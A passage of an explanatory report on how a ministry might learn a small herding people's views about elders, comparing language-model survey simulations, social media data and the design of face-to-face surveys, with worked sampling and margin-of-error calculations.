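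The model also put the countries in reverse order on 11 of the 42 questions. The strongest reversal, with a correlation of −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The cause was mostly the answer scale, not a deep misunderstanding of Europe. On most questions the prompt gave only a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5, without labelling the ends. On ten of the 11 reversed questions, lower numbers meant more agreement, with 1 meaning strong agreement.

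Wang labelled both ends of the scale in words on 22 questions, and the median correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.65. The model had learned which countries were more tolerant but had misread the direction of the scale. An auditor who left out the labels would have blamed the low correlation on gaps in what the model had learned, and a ministry that left them out could be told that the herders reject their elders when the model had learned the opposite.

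Wang also shows how easily a good summary figure can hide such failures. Across all 1,260 combinations of country and question, the correlation is 0.82. Much of that arises because some questions have answers from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4, so a model that gives bigger numbers on the longer scales will look well informed about Europe. Anyone reading an audit should look for separate results for each question.

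The bottom row of the table is perhaps the most useful for someone without a survey of the herders. For that row, Wang predicted each country's average by averaging the other countries in its region. This ranked countries about as well as the model did, since the gap between 0.55 and 0.52 is within the variation between two runs of the same prompt. But it predicted the actual level of support much better. With every scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the regional average had a median error of 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the model, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. If someone has surveyed neighboring herding peoples, their average is likely to be a better first guess than anything from a small language model.

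Wang's study is a single-author preprint about Europe, where neighbouring countries have excellent surveys. The models it used are small by current standards, at 7 and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and a larger model might make better use of the facts about each person. The advantage of using neighbours' surveys may also shrink in regions where neighbouring peoples live very differently.

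### Advice to a Nigerian and a Japanese user

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in questionnaires. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or whether an eldest child should leave ageing parents to work abroad. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 pieces of advice to users from ten countries. Two other models rated each piece from 1 (strongly focused on the group) to 5 (strongly focused on the individual), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with World Values Survey figures.

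On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey figures, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata takes this as a sign that the models' picture of Japan as a society of hierarchy and duty is outdated.

The numbers don't support that explanation well, though it is plausible. The paper's published ratings average about 3.9 for advice to Nigerians and 3.7 for advice to the Japanese, so almost all of the difference between the two results comes from the survey figures, which look unreliable. The paper uses question 71 to measure deference to authority and question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but in the survey's standard questionnaire, question 71 appears to be about confidence in the government and question 45 about greater respect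 for authority. The paper also puts Nigeria at exactly 1 and Japan at exactly 5 on "divorce", explaining that their averages lie at the ends of the scale. That could only be true if every respondent in each country gave the same extreme answer.

Advice on the English dilemmas had an average rating of 4.2 when the user mentioned no country. When the user added a sentence naming their country, the average fell to 3.7, but most of the advice stayed on the individualist side of the scale. India was an exception, at about 3.0. Ten dilemmas are a small test, though, and the models that rated the advice may lean the same way as the models that gave it.

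### The case for simulation

Hope for simulating surveys goes back to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3 short life stories based on real respondents to an American election survey. The simulated answers to political questions were related to one another much as the real ones were. Wang cites two later successes. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) showed that GPT-4 could predict the effects researchers had measured in 70 survey experiments on national samples of Americans. Park and colleagues (2024) gave models interviews or survey answers from real people, and the models then matched those people's answers to other questions 82–86% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

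Hu and colleagues ran the broadest test, comparing 45 models with 20 sets of human answers from more than 130 countries. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, meaning it closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and the actual human answers. Opinion surveys were among the tasks that models handled best, and these included Afrobarometer, which covers 39 African countries. Larger models did better, and skill at simulation was closely correlated with performance on tests of broad knowledge, so there is good reason to expect these tools to keep improving.

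But most of those successes concern Americans, about whom the models' training data includes a great deal of text, and the ones based on interviews require interviewing people first. In the same test, ten of the 45 models did worse than a uniform guess. Scores also fell when a model answered as a particular group instead of the general population, by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups disagree, so the typical loss is probably smaller. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with ordinary regressions on life satisfaction in 64 countries, and according to Wang, the regressions did better.

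Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after the tuning that makes a model into a helpful assistant. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but made them worse on questions where opinion is most evenly divided. They explain that pretraining rewards a model for keeping some probability on minority views, while tuning rewards it for finding one good answer. If the herders are evenly divided over their elders, the tuned chatbot that a ministry is most likely to use has the wrong training for predicting their views.

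The case for simulating the herders' answers with a language model alone seems weak. It looks better when researchers combine the model's predictions with answers from even a few real respondents, which can expose and correct the model's errors.

### What the audits can't reach

None of these studies put survey questions to the strongest models of late 2026. Jian and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and the best model in Hu and colleagues' test dates from early 2025. Jeripity Venkata used the newest models of the three, but had them give advice rather than predict survey answers. Current models would very likely score higher on average.

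Better models may not treat countries more equally. In the audit by Jian and colleagues, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was more accurate than the two smaller versions, but its accuracy was the most uneven across countries of all nine models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was no better than the 8-billion-parameter version. Better models may learn mostly about places that have a lot written about them.

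An audit needs human answers to compare with, so it can only cover societies that someone has surveyed. Jian and colleagues cover 59 countries rather than the peoples within them, and only four of those countries (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) are south of the Sahara. Surveyed societies also tend to have more text, including reports of the surveys themselves. Nobody has published a figure about the herders and their elders, whereas a model's training text may include the published figure showing that most Iraqis trust their families completely, even if this did little to improve the model's answers.

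So the audits probably overstate how accurately a model would answer questions about the herders. The ministry could reduce the problem by testing the model on the least documented peoples for whom any survey exists, but it would still have to assume that a good result there also holds for the herders.

### Reading values off social media

A researcher might hope to use people's online behavior instead of a survey or a simulation. *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans* (Obradovich et al., 2022) compared countries by the topics that interested their Facebook users. The resulting cultural distances between countries agreed fairly well with distances based on surveys. The method can also compare regions within a country.

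Even a sample of two billion people leaves out everyone who lacks an account. Statisticians call this *coverage error*, the error that arises when a sampling method cannot reach some members of a population, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. As noted above, 49.2% of all herders favour the elders, but only 30% of those in town do. If 20,000 herders in town use Facebook and hold views typical of herders there, and no herders on the pastures use it, a researcher who reads every account will report 30% support with great precision.

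Even people who are online may not post what they think. Kazemi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's answers were furthest from the survey results in countries such as Ethiopia and Tajikistan, where the government restricts speech. People there may tell an interviewer things in private that they would never publish. If so, more text from those countries would not bring a model closer to their views.

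It is also hard to decide which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and asked 1,079 people to rate which of 19 basic values each one expressed. They had first dropped more than a third of the usable English posts because software classified them as too hard to follow. The raters still agreed with one another only weakly, and an off-the-shelf language model's ratings agreed with theirs even less. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Its raters all saw a concern for equality in it, but they disagreed about whether it also expressed humility.

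Epstein and colleagues dealt with this by training a model to predict how each reader would interpret a post. Such a model could help design a news feed, but it doesn't show what the writer values. Outsiders reading a herder's joke about his uncle, in a second language, would presumably agree even less than these raters did.

### Signs that the answer is a guess

The ministry can't compare a model's answers about the herders with the herders' own, but it can look for the signs of error that researchers found where they could make that comparison.

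- The answers vary too little. The ministry can ask the model to answer as a widow on the pastures, a clan head and a young trader in town, over twenty or so questions. In Wang's main test, simulated people varied only about 60% as much as real people in the same country, and the averages for different countries varied less than a third as much as they should have.
- The answers resemble those of a better-documented society. The ministry can put the same questions about the country's majority, about Americans and about a famous herding people such as the Maasai. It can also invent a people and give them a name. If the answers for the herders hardly differ from those for the invented people, the model is working from the word "herders" and nothing more.
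- The answers change with the format. The ministry can reverse the order of the options, name the ends of the scale, and ask for percentages instead of a letter. A model that knows what the herders think should give about the same result each time.

If any of these turns up, the ministry should treat the model's figure as a guess. The figure may still be wrong even if none does, because a stereotype learned from newspapers can be detailed, distinctive and stable.

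The ministry can still make one modest use of the model by writing down its prediction before interviews begin, next to the average for neighbouring herding peoples, and then seeing which comes closer to the answers. Interviewers could also use the two guesses to spot surprising answers. If an answer is 40 points from both, for example, the translation of the question deserves a second look.

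## Running or reusing a survey where few people are online

The ministry needs people's own answers to compare with its two guesses. Interviews are expensive, so it should first check whether someone has already asked the herders, or peoples like them, about elders and land. Several large programmes regularly interview people in countries where many are offline, and most share their data with researchers for free.

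### The main programmes

The World Values Survey has the widest range of questions about values. Its subjects include national identity, trust in other people, immigration and gender equality, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. The current questionnaire has over 200 questions, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond. The current round, the eighth, began in January 2024 and is due to end in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' page *World Values Survey*. For most countries, the newest published answers therefore come from the previous round, which is described in the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. National teams have to raise their own money. The British team won a public grant of £1 million for its 2026 survey, a sum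 few teams in poor countries could hope to raise.

Afrobarometer, a research network, interviews people face to face in the language they choose (*Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa as supply wanes*, 2026). If the herders' country is in Africa, the ministry should check Afrobarometer's surveys first, because some earlier rounds asked about traditional leaders and who settles local disputes. Most of the other questions concern democracy, government and living conditions. Afrobarometer (2026) announced in July that it had begun its eleventh round, which should reach up to 40 countries by the end of 2027.

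The Gallup World Poll covers the most countries but is the least useful on values. Gallup (2025) describes its core questions as mostly yes-or-no, on topics such as food, jobs, safety and health. Other organisations can add questions, and one added in 2025 is of a kind the ministry needs. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes this question, in which respondents judge how serious a threat most people in their country consider climate change to be. It measures what people believe about one another's views, which surveys of this size rarely do.

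The regional programmes outside Africa concentrate on politics. Arab Barometer finished interviewing for its ninth round in May 2026 and plans to release the data this autumn. Latinobarómetro surveys attitudes to democracy, the economy and society, and its latest report dates from 2024. The AmericasBarometer, a second Latin American programme, planned to cover 22 countries in 2025/26 and was still collecting answers in March, according to IEP's *Barómetro de las Américas 2025/26 Perú* (2026). Asian Barometer's data page, *資料釋出* (Data release), lists sixth-round data for 11 countries, and its *Release Of Sixth Wave Data For Singapore from now on* (2026) announces data for a twelfth.

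| Programme | Latest round with figures | Countries or territories | Interviews | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, with its European counterpart | 2017–2022 | 92 | over 156,000 | mostly face to face |
| Afrobarometer | 2024–2025 | 38 | 50,961 | face to face |
| Arab Barometer | 2025–2026 | 9 | over 10,000 | face to face |
| Latinobarómetro | 2024 | about 18 a year | about 20,000 a year | mostly face to face |
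| Asian Barometer | sixth, begun in 2020 | 12 released | about 1,200 per country | mostly face to face |
| Gallup World Poll | 2025 | 140 | 143,459 | face to face in 93, phone in 46, web in China |

American aid paid for part of this work until the United States shut its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. Afrobarometer's *AB Update February 2025* (2025) lists the agency among its funders, and GHDx, a catalogue of health and survey data, lists it among past funders of Arab Barometer. According to Afrobarometer's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), the closure hurt Afrobarometer's work and derailed some of the national organisations that carry out its surveys, but Afrobarometer still completed the survey round.

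Arab Barometer gives lack of money as one reason for leaving countries out. It interviewed 26,000 people in 12 countries in 2021–22, according to Arab News' *Arab Barometer Report*. Arab Barometer's *Data Downloads* lists only eight countries for 2023–24, before the cuts, so the cuts can't explain the whole decline.

### Whom they miss

Some governments refuse to allow surveys. Niger's military rulers objected to questions about democracy and then denied Afrobarometer a permit. War prevented surveys in Ethiopia and Sudan. Interviewers completed one in Burkina Faso, but so many people had fled their homes that the sample was skewed, and Afrobarometer left the results out of its combined data. Afrobarometer is still studying whether it could work in Eritrea, Rwanda, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In South Asia, Asian Barometer offers data only from its first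 two rounds, which ended in 2008.

If the best-known survey programme missed a country, another may have covered it. The Arab Center reports that researchers interviewed 40,130 people for the Arab Opinion Index in 2024 and 2025. *About AOI 2025* lists Sudan, Libya, Algeria and Saudi Arabia among the index's 15 countries, and Arab Barometer's latest round included none of these four.

Even good national surveys miss nomads. Gallup excludes nomadic residents, homeless people and anyone in group housing, and may leave out places that interviewers can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. Both rules would probably exclude the herders on the pastures. Their absence would hardly affect the national result. If 20% of other people, 30% of herders in town and 54% of those on the pastures favour the elders, leaving out the pastures lowers national support from 20.9% to 20.1%. But any herders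 left in the data would live in town, so the survey would understate herders' support for the elders as badly as their Facebook accounts would.

Language excludes more people. Gallup translates its questionnaire into each country's "major conversational languages", and the herders' language is unlikely to be one. Without a translation, an interviewer can talk only to herders who speak the national language, who will again tend to be traders and people in town. A survey can include smaller languages if someone pays for it. LAPOP's *Barómetro de las Américas 2025/26 Cuestionario Máster* (2025) lists Quechua, Aymara and Guaraní among the AmericasBarometer's interview languages.

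Before using a survey's data, the ministry should check which areas and people the survey left out, which languages the interviewers used, and how old the census behind the sample was. For its 2025 survey in the Gambia, for example, Gallup drew its sample from a 2013 census (*Gambia 2025 Methodology*, 2026).

### What 36 herders can show

Suppose a national survey of 1,200 people did include the herders, and interviewers questioned eight people in each of 150 places. Interviewing people in clusters like these reduces travel, but neighbours tend to think alike, so the eighth person in a village adds less information than someone from elsewhere would. Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intra-cluster correlation*, the share of the variation in answers that lies between clusters. It is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone within each cluster gives the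 same answer.

The *design effect* shows how much clustering increases the variance of the result. With m people in each cluster and an intra-cluster correlation of ρ,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.1, this gives 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independently drawn respondents that would give the same precision. Here it is 1,200 / 1.7, or about 706. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

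margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / effective sample size)

where p is the share giving an answer. The margin is widest when p is one half, and here that makes it 3.7 points.

Published margins are often narrower than this. Afrobarometer's usual margin for 1,200 people is 3 points, according to MyJoyOnline. The formula gives about the same figure without clustering. A Taiwanese report held by SRDA, a data archive, gives 2.5 points for 1,532 people and states that this assumes a simple random sample. Gallup's margins account for respondent weights, but Gallup advises anyone making decisions with its data to use software that also accounts for clustering.

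The herders make up 3% of the country, so the 1,200 respondents would include about 36 of them, perhaps in five clusters. With 7.2 herders per cluster, the design effect is 1.62, the effective sample size is about 22 and the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. If half of the 36 favour the elders, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the ministry already knows how alike neighbours are. If it has to estimate this from five clusters, the 1.96 in the formula becomes about 2.78, and the margin grows to 29 points. The survey may also include fewer than five herder clusters. If the herders live apart from other people and the organisers ignore this when they choose the 150 places, there is about a one in six chance that two or fewer will be herders' settlements.

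This problem affects anyone who uses these surveys to test language models. Hu and colleagues built SimBench from 20 sets of human answers, but only five, including Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, had enough respondents to report results for groups that share one trait, such as an age band. They left out groups that combine two traits, such as women aged 30 to 49, because those groups had too few respondents.

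### What an added sample would buy

Enlarging the whole national survey is an inefficient way to learn more about herders. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, South Africa's World Values Survey team interviewed roughly three times as many people as teams in other countries did, to capture the country's diversity. If the ministry did the same, it would pay for 2,400 more interviews but reach only about 72 more herders, and the margin of error for herders would still be 12 points. Interviewing extra herders, which survey researchers call an oversample or booster, works better. The table gives the margin for herders alone, again with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1.

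| Herders interviewed | Clusters | Effective sample size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, from the national survey | 5 | 22 | 21 points |
| 200 | 25 of 8 people | 118 | 9.0 points |
| 400 | 50 of 8 people | 235 | 6.4 points |
| 400 | 100 of 4 people | 308 | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 100 of 8 people | 471 | 4.5 points |

Most of the improvement in precision comes from the first 200 interviews. After that, visiting more places with fewer interviews in each can help as much as interviewing more people, though travel may cost more than the interviews. An intra-cluster correlation of 0.1 may be too low for this question, because people in one valley have the same elders and probably hold similar opinions of them. If the correlation is 0.3, the margin of error for 400 people in clusters of eight rises from 6.4 points to 8.6.

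How many interviews the ministry needs depends on how close the herders are to an even split. If 70% favour the elders, 200 interviews will show a clear majority. If 54% do, it needs about 1,000. If the true figure is 49.2%, as in the example of town and pasture, it would need more than 20,000 to show that the elders fall short of a majority. No ministry will pay for that, and it would be more useful to report that the herders are about evenly divided.

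The written target also requires separate results for women and townspeople. A sample of 400 herders would include about 200 women, four in each of the 50 clusters, so the margin for women would be 7.9 points. Only 80 of the 400 would live in town, in ten clusters, so their margin would be 14 points. Interviewing 200 herders in town and 200 on the pastures would give each group a margin of 9 points, but would raise the margin for all herders from 6.4 points to 7.5.

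Researchers who combine the extra interviews with the national survey have to weight the responses. With 36 herders from the original survey and 400 more, each herder represents about 690 people and each non-herder about 8,300. Without weights, herders would make up 27% of the combined sample instead of 3%.

### Drawing a sample without a list

These margins apply only to a *probability sample*, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Where the state keeps a reliable population register, researchers can draw names from it. Elsewhere they usually draw places first, then households, then one person in each household.

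The standard method gives a place with twice as many households twice the chance of selection, then takes the same number of households from each selected place. Suppose researchers select 50 places and eight households in each. A place with H of the population's T households has a 50 × H/T chance of selection, and each household in a selected place has an 8/H chance. The product is 400/T, so every household has the same overall chance of selection, whatever the size of the place.

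Selecting villages in proportion to their size works only if someone knows the sizes. Where Gallup has only a list of village names below the regional level, it draws villages at random regardless of size, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. A household in a selected village of 50 then has a far better chance of being chosen than one in a selected village of 1,000, and researchers have to estimate the village sizes afterwards to correct for this.

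Where the census is old, researchers can sample squares on a population map instead of villages. WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, publishes maps that divide countries into squares about 100 metres across and estimate how many people live in each one. The estimates typically spread census totals over the squares using satellite images of buildings, roads and land use, so an old census still makes the totals wrong. A satellite may also miss a tent or photograph a camp that has since moved.

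Arab Barometer's *Syria Technical Report and Methodology* (2025) describes a survey in Syria, where war had displaced much of the population. The researchers used June 2025 population estimates from the International Organization for Migration, a United Nations agency. They sampled camps for displaced people as a separate group, selecting ten camps and 110 other places. In three weeks, interviewers completed 1,229 interviews in Arabic and Kurdish.

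Researchers can survey people who move with their animals by sampling land. Himelein, Eckman and Murray tested this in Ethiopia's Afar region in 2012 and described it in *Sampling Nomads* (2014). They picked random points on a map, drew a circle around each, and sent interviewers to question every eligible household inside, 784 in all.

Suppose the herders' pastures cover 40,000 square kilometres and hold 40,000 households. A hundred circles with a radius of one kilometre cover 314 square kilometres, or about 0.8% of the land, so each household has about a 0.8% chance of being inside one, wherever it has pitched its tent that day. The researchers can expect to find about 314 households, although many circles will be empty and one may contain a whole camp. They can find more households by placing more circles near water in the dry season, as long as they record how likely each area was to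 be chosen and correct for the differences.

### From the household to the answer

When interviewers reach a village, many organisations have them choose households by a random walk. Under Gallup's rule, as Lloyd's Register Foundation describes it, the interviewer stands with their back to the entrance of a given starting point, goes right, and tries every third household. This can favour some households, because a house near a junction lies on more possible routes than one at the end of a lane. In *Selection Errors of Random Route Samples* (2014), the sociologist Johannes Bauer simulated such walks through a German city and found that households had unequal chances of selection under all the rules he tested. An interviewer can also skip a house with a fierce dog without the office knowing. It is safer, though slower, to have one person list every household and another draw the sample from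 the list.

Absent people are a bigger problem for the ministry. Gallup's interviewers may try a household three times before they replace it with another. If young men spend weeks away with the animals, this practice will replace them, unnoticed, with people who stay near the tents. The ministry could time the survey for a season when the herds are close, or send interviewers out to the men.

Within a household, interviewers should select the respondent at random, because the person who comes to the door may well be the senior man. They usually list all the adults and use a tablet or a printed table called a Kish grid to choose one. Someone who lives alone is certain to be chosen, while each person in a household of five adults has a one in five chance, so the analyst gives an answer from the larger household five times the weight. Afrobarometer also has interviewers alternate between men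 and women, according to a reposted Afrobarometer release. In a few Middle Eastern and Asian countries, Gallup selects only among adults of the interviewer's own sex. The herders may insist on the same rule, in which case a team without women would get no answers from women.

The herders' language has no written form, so interviewers can't read out a printed translation. If each of 20 interviewers translates on the spot, they will all word the questions differently. The team can agree on one spoken version, record it, and have every interviewer play the recording. Few people will remember four answer options after hearing them once, but respondents can point to pictures of an elder, a court and an office, or put a stone in one of several bowls. They can also do this while the interviewer looks away. The team needs to test separately whether the spoken version means what the ministry intended.

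In *Who's Asking?* (2016), Adida, Ferree and colleagues found in Afrobarometer data from 14 countries that people answered some questions differently when the interviewer came from their own ethnic group. The ministry can't solve this problem just by hiring herders as interviewers, because a widow may speak more frankly to a stranger than to a herder who is the clan head's nephew.

Even small differences between interviewers can make a survey's estimates much less precise, because each interviewer questions many people. If interviewers account for 2% of the variation in answers and each does 40 interviews, the formula for clusters gives a design effect of 1.78, about as large as the one from the villages. With 20 interviews each, it falls to 1.38. The ministry should therefore hire more interviewers, assign them to places at random where it can, and record who did each interview.

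### Phones, recordings and the web

A phone survey is quick and avoids dangerous roads. Afrobarometer dialled random numbers to survey Zimbabweans' views on presidential term limits, aiming for 1,200 interviews, and finished in 12 days. But a phone survey can reach only people with a phone and a signal. When the pandemic forced Gallup to move its whole poll to the phone in 2020, its samples represented only adults with access to a phone.

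Random dialling is also an inefficient way to find members of a small group. Herders are 3% of the population, so the ministry would have to reach over 13,000 people to find 400 of them, and more if herders are less likely to own phones. Phones are more useful for a second round of questions, if interviewers collect numbers on their first visit. The ministry would then know which herders it could not call back and how their first answers differed from those of the herders it reached.

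In an automated voice survey, a computer calls people and plays recorded questions, which they answer by pressing keys. This suits an unwritten language, since any fluent speaker can make the recording, and some people may answer a machine more frankly than they would a neighbour. But many hang up, nobody is there to explain a question, and researchers can't tell whether the husband or the wife is pressing the keys. If the phone belongs to the husband, the survey can easily miss the wife altogether.

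AI voice interviewers are meant to restore some of the conversation. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon and colleagues, 2025) reports two pilots with members of an American survey panel. Such a system has to recognise what people say, and there are no recordings of the herders' language to train it on. A simpler system that plays questions recorded by a herder and recognises only a few answers, such as the words for "elders" and "court", might work sooner. Someone would first have to record many herders saying those words and check the system's errors separately for women, old people and each dialect.

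Online surveys exclude the most people. Even Gallup used volunteers from commercial web panels for its 2025 survey in China. It set quotas for age, sex, region and education, but nobody knows how likely a given person was to join such a panel, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply. Quotas also can't bring in people who are offline, so a panel company could fill its quota of rural people over 60 without reaching any herders.

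### Whom AI developers have asked

AI developers have begun to consult the public, mostly online, about how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a model and vote on them. In August 2025, OpenAI published a similar exercise in which over 1,000 people from various countries judged its models' answers. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys about AI, each with about 1,000 participants from dozens of countries.

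These consultations have given ordinary users some say over decisions that company staff would otherwise make alone, and the international ones include people from countries that developers often ignore. But they can't describe a small society. Even if a consultation drew 1,000 people from around the world in exact proportion to population, the herders would have an average of one participant every 27 rounds or so. That person would also have to be online and, in many cases, able to read one of the languages on offer, so would most likely have moved to town.

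Recruiting more participants from the same online panels would do little to change this. A developer who wants the herders' views would do better to pay for a few extra questions in the ministry's 400 interviews.

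## Checking that the answers mean what they seem to mean

Suppose the ministry has paid for its 400 interviews, the sample is sound, and 70% of the herders point to the picture of an elder. The margin of error accounts only for chance in which herders were chosen. A herder may also have misunderstood the question, agreed out of politeness, or worried about who was listening. Interviewing more herders won't help, because their answers will have the same problems.

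### Translation

The traditional check is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the translated version back into the original language and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches gross errors, but a skilled translator can often guess what a clumsy sentence is supposed to mean and correct it, so the comparison misses the problem. The European Social Survey instead has two translators work separately and then settle their differences with a reviewer.

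For an unwritten language, the two translators can each record a version of the question. The team then plays the recordings to herders who have never heard the original and asks them to explain the question in their own words. One translator may have chosen a verb for "settle" that means making peace between the households, and the other a verb that means deciding who gets the land. Many herders might want elders to make the peace and a court to decide about the land, so the choice of verb could reverse the result.

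Even an accurately translated question can mean different things to people in different societies. Many surveys ask whether "most people" can be trusted. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011), Delhey, Newton and Welzel compared answers from 51 countries and concluded that people in countries such as China tend to take "most people" to mean a narrower circle than people in rich Western countries do. A high level of reported trust may therefore mostly reflect trust in acquaintances. Surveys can fix this by asking about specific people, such as a neighbour or someone the respondent is meeting for the first time.

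The ministry can also test a translation on herders who speak both languages, by asking a random half of them the question in one language and the rest in the other. A large gap between the two groups' answers would show that the versions aren't equivalent. But most of these herders will be traders or live in town, so they may understand words that confuse people on the pastures.

### Unfamiliar scales and the habit of agreeing

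People who have filled in many forms know how to use five boxes running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but someone who has never been to school may not. Researchers can check with practice questions that have known answers. For example, they can lay out five stones to stand for the scale and ask herders to place a young goat, an adult goat and a camel on it by weight. A herder who puts the adult goat and the camel on the same stone hasn't understood the scale. It often helps to ask people first whether they agree, and then whether they agree a little or a lot.

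People also use scales differently, whatever the subject. Some favour the ends, which survey researchers call extreme responding. Others show *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with any statement. Acquiescence could easily mislead the ministry, because a herder who agrees with everything will agree with a statement about the elders whether or not they believe it.

To detect whether people are agreeing with any statement they hear, the ministry can put opposite statements to two random halves of the sample. Suppose 70% of one half agree that elders should settle land disputes, and 60% of the other half agree that a court should settle them rather than elders. These add up to 130%, although nobody can sincerely hold both views. If 30% of herders agree with anything and the rest answer sincerely, then 40% of all herders sincerely favour the elders. They make up 57% of those who answer sincerely,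 well below the original 70%.

The correction assumes that the people who agree with everything would otherwise think like the rest, which may be wrong if they are older or poorer. It is better to have people choose between elders, a court, a government officer and someone else, as the ministry's written target already does. But people who hear a list read aloud tend to favour the last options, so the options should be recorded in several orders, with each respondent hearing one order at random.

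### The interviewer, the neighbours and fear

Respondents often try to please whoever is asking, and visitors can have this effect just by being present. In *The White-Man Effect* (2015), Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi had people in 60 villages in Sierra Leone divide money between themselves and someone else, and varied at random whether a white foreigner was present. People gave away 19% more when the foreigner was there. The herders' answers may shift in the same way if they think the ministry wants to hear good things about courts, or an aid agency wants to hear them about tradition.

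The ministry can measure this pressure by having a random half of the herders answer aloud and the other half drop a marked stone into a covered bowl. If 70% choose the elders aloud but only 50% in private, many herders are hiding their views. With 200 people in each half, and ignoring clustering, the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points, so the test can detect strong pressure but not slight reluctance.

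Some people will be afraid even to use the bowl. A *list experiment* lets them respond without revealing their answer to any single question. Half the respondents hear three harmless statements and say how many, but not which, are true of them. The other half hear the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I would take a land quarrel to court, against the elders' wishes." If the average count is 1.5 in the first half and 1.8 in the second, the sensitive statement is true of an estimated 30% of people. The Saudi survey of married men used this method to check whether their support for women working was sincere.

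The secrecy makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 0.9, 400 interviews give a margin of error of about 18 points, compared with 4.5 points for a direct question. Respondents also have to keep a running count in their heads. Kramon and Weghorst, in *(Mis)Measuring Sensitive Attitudes with the List Experiment* (2019), tried the method in Kenya with harmless lists about food and daily activities. More than 40% of people gave a count that contradicted their own direct answers, and the errors were concentrated among those with less schooling and weaker arithmetic. Cartoons and a private way to keep count improved the results considerably. For the herders, it is probably better to try the covered bowl first.

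### Judging by local standards

When people rate how much they respect their elders, most compare themselves with those around them. A young herder who obeys his uncle in nearly everything may call himself disrespectful because his cousins obey in everything. Heine and colleagues named this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002). Experts on East Asia and North America agreed that East Asians put more weight on the group, but ordinary rating questions did not show the difference. When the researchers changed the group that people compared themselves with, the expected difference grew.

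The same thing happens with health and living standards. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* points out that a Kuwaiti may see destitution in an economy that a Yemeni calls moderate.

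King and colleagues proposed a correction that uses *anchoring vignettes*. Respondents rate themselves and then, on the same scale, several invented people described in short stories. Every respondent hears the same stories, so if two groups rate the invented people differently, they must be using the scale differently.

The best-known test compared 430 people in two Chinese provinces with 551 people in three Mexican ones in 2002. Respondents were asked how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They also rated how much say five invented people had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose neighbours were about to vote out the politician in charge, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. In the raw answers about themselves, the Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans, who had recently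 voted their ruling party out of power.

The researchers then recoded each person's answer by where it fell among that person's ratings of the five stories, which reversed the order of the two countries. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below Moses's.

A simplified version shows how such a reversal can happen. If y is a person's rating of their own situation, and z₁ and z₂ are the same person's ratings of the worst and best stories, then

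corrected rating = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Suppose a herder rates the fairness of his own elders 3 out of 5. He rates the elders in a story of open favouritism 1 and those in a story of scrupulous hearings 4. His corrected rating, which places his own elders on a scale from the first story to the second, is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.67. A herder in the next valley rates his own elders 4 and the elders in the same two stories 3 and 5, so his corrected rating is (4 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 0.5. The second herder gave his elders the higher score, but they rank lower when both ratings are measured against the same stories.

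The method assumes that people apply the scale to the stories as they apply it to themselves, and that they all understand each story in the same way. A herder violates the first assumption if he expects more of his own elders than of strangers, and the second if he thinks the favoured household in the story had the better claim. In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older English people's ratings of their physical and mental abilities, and mostly rejected them.

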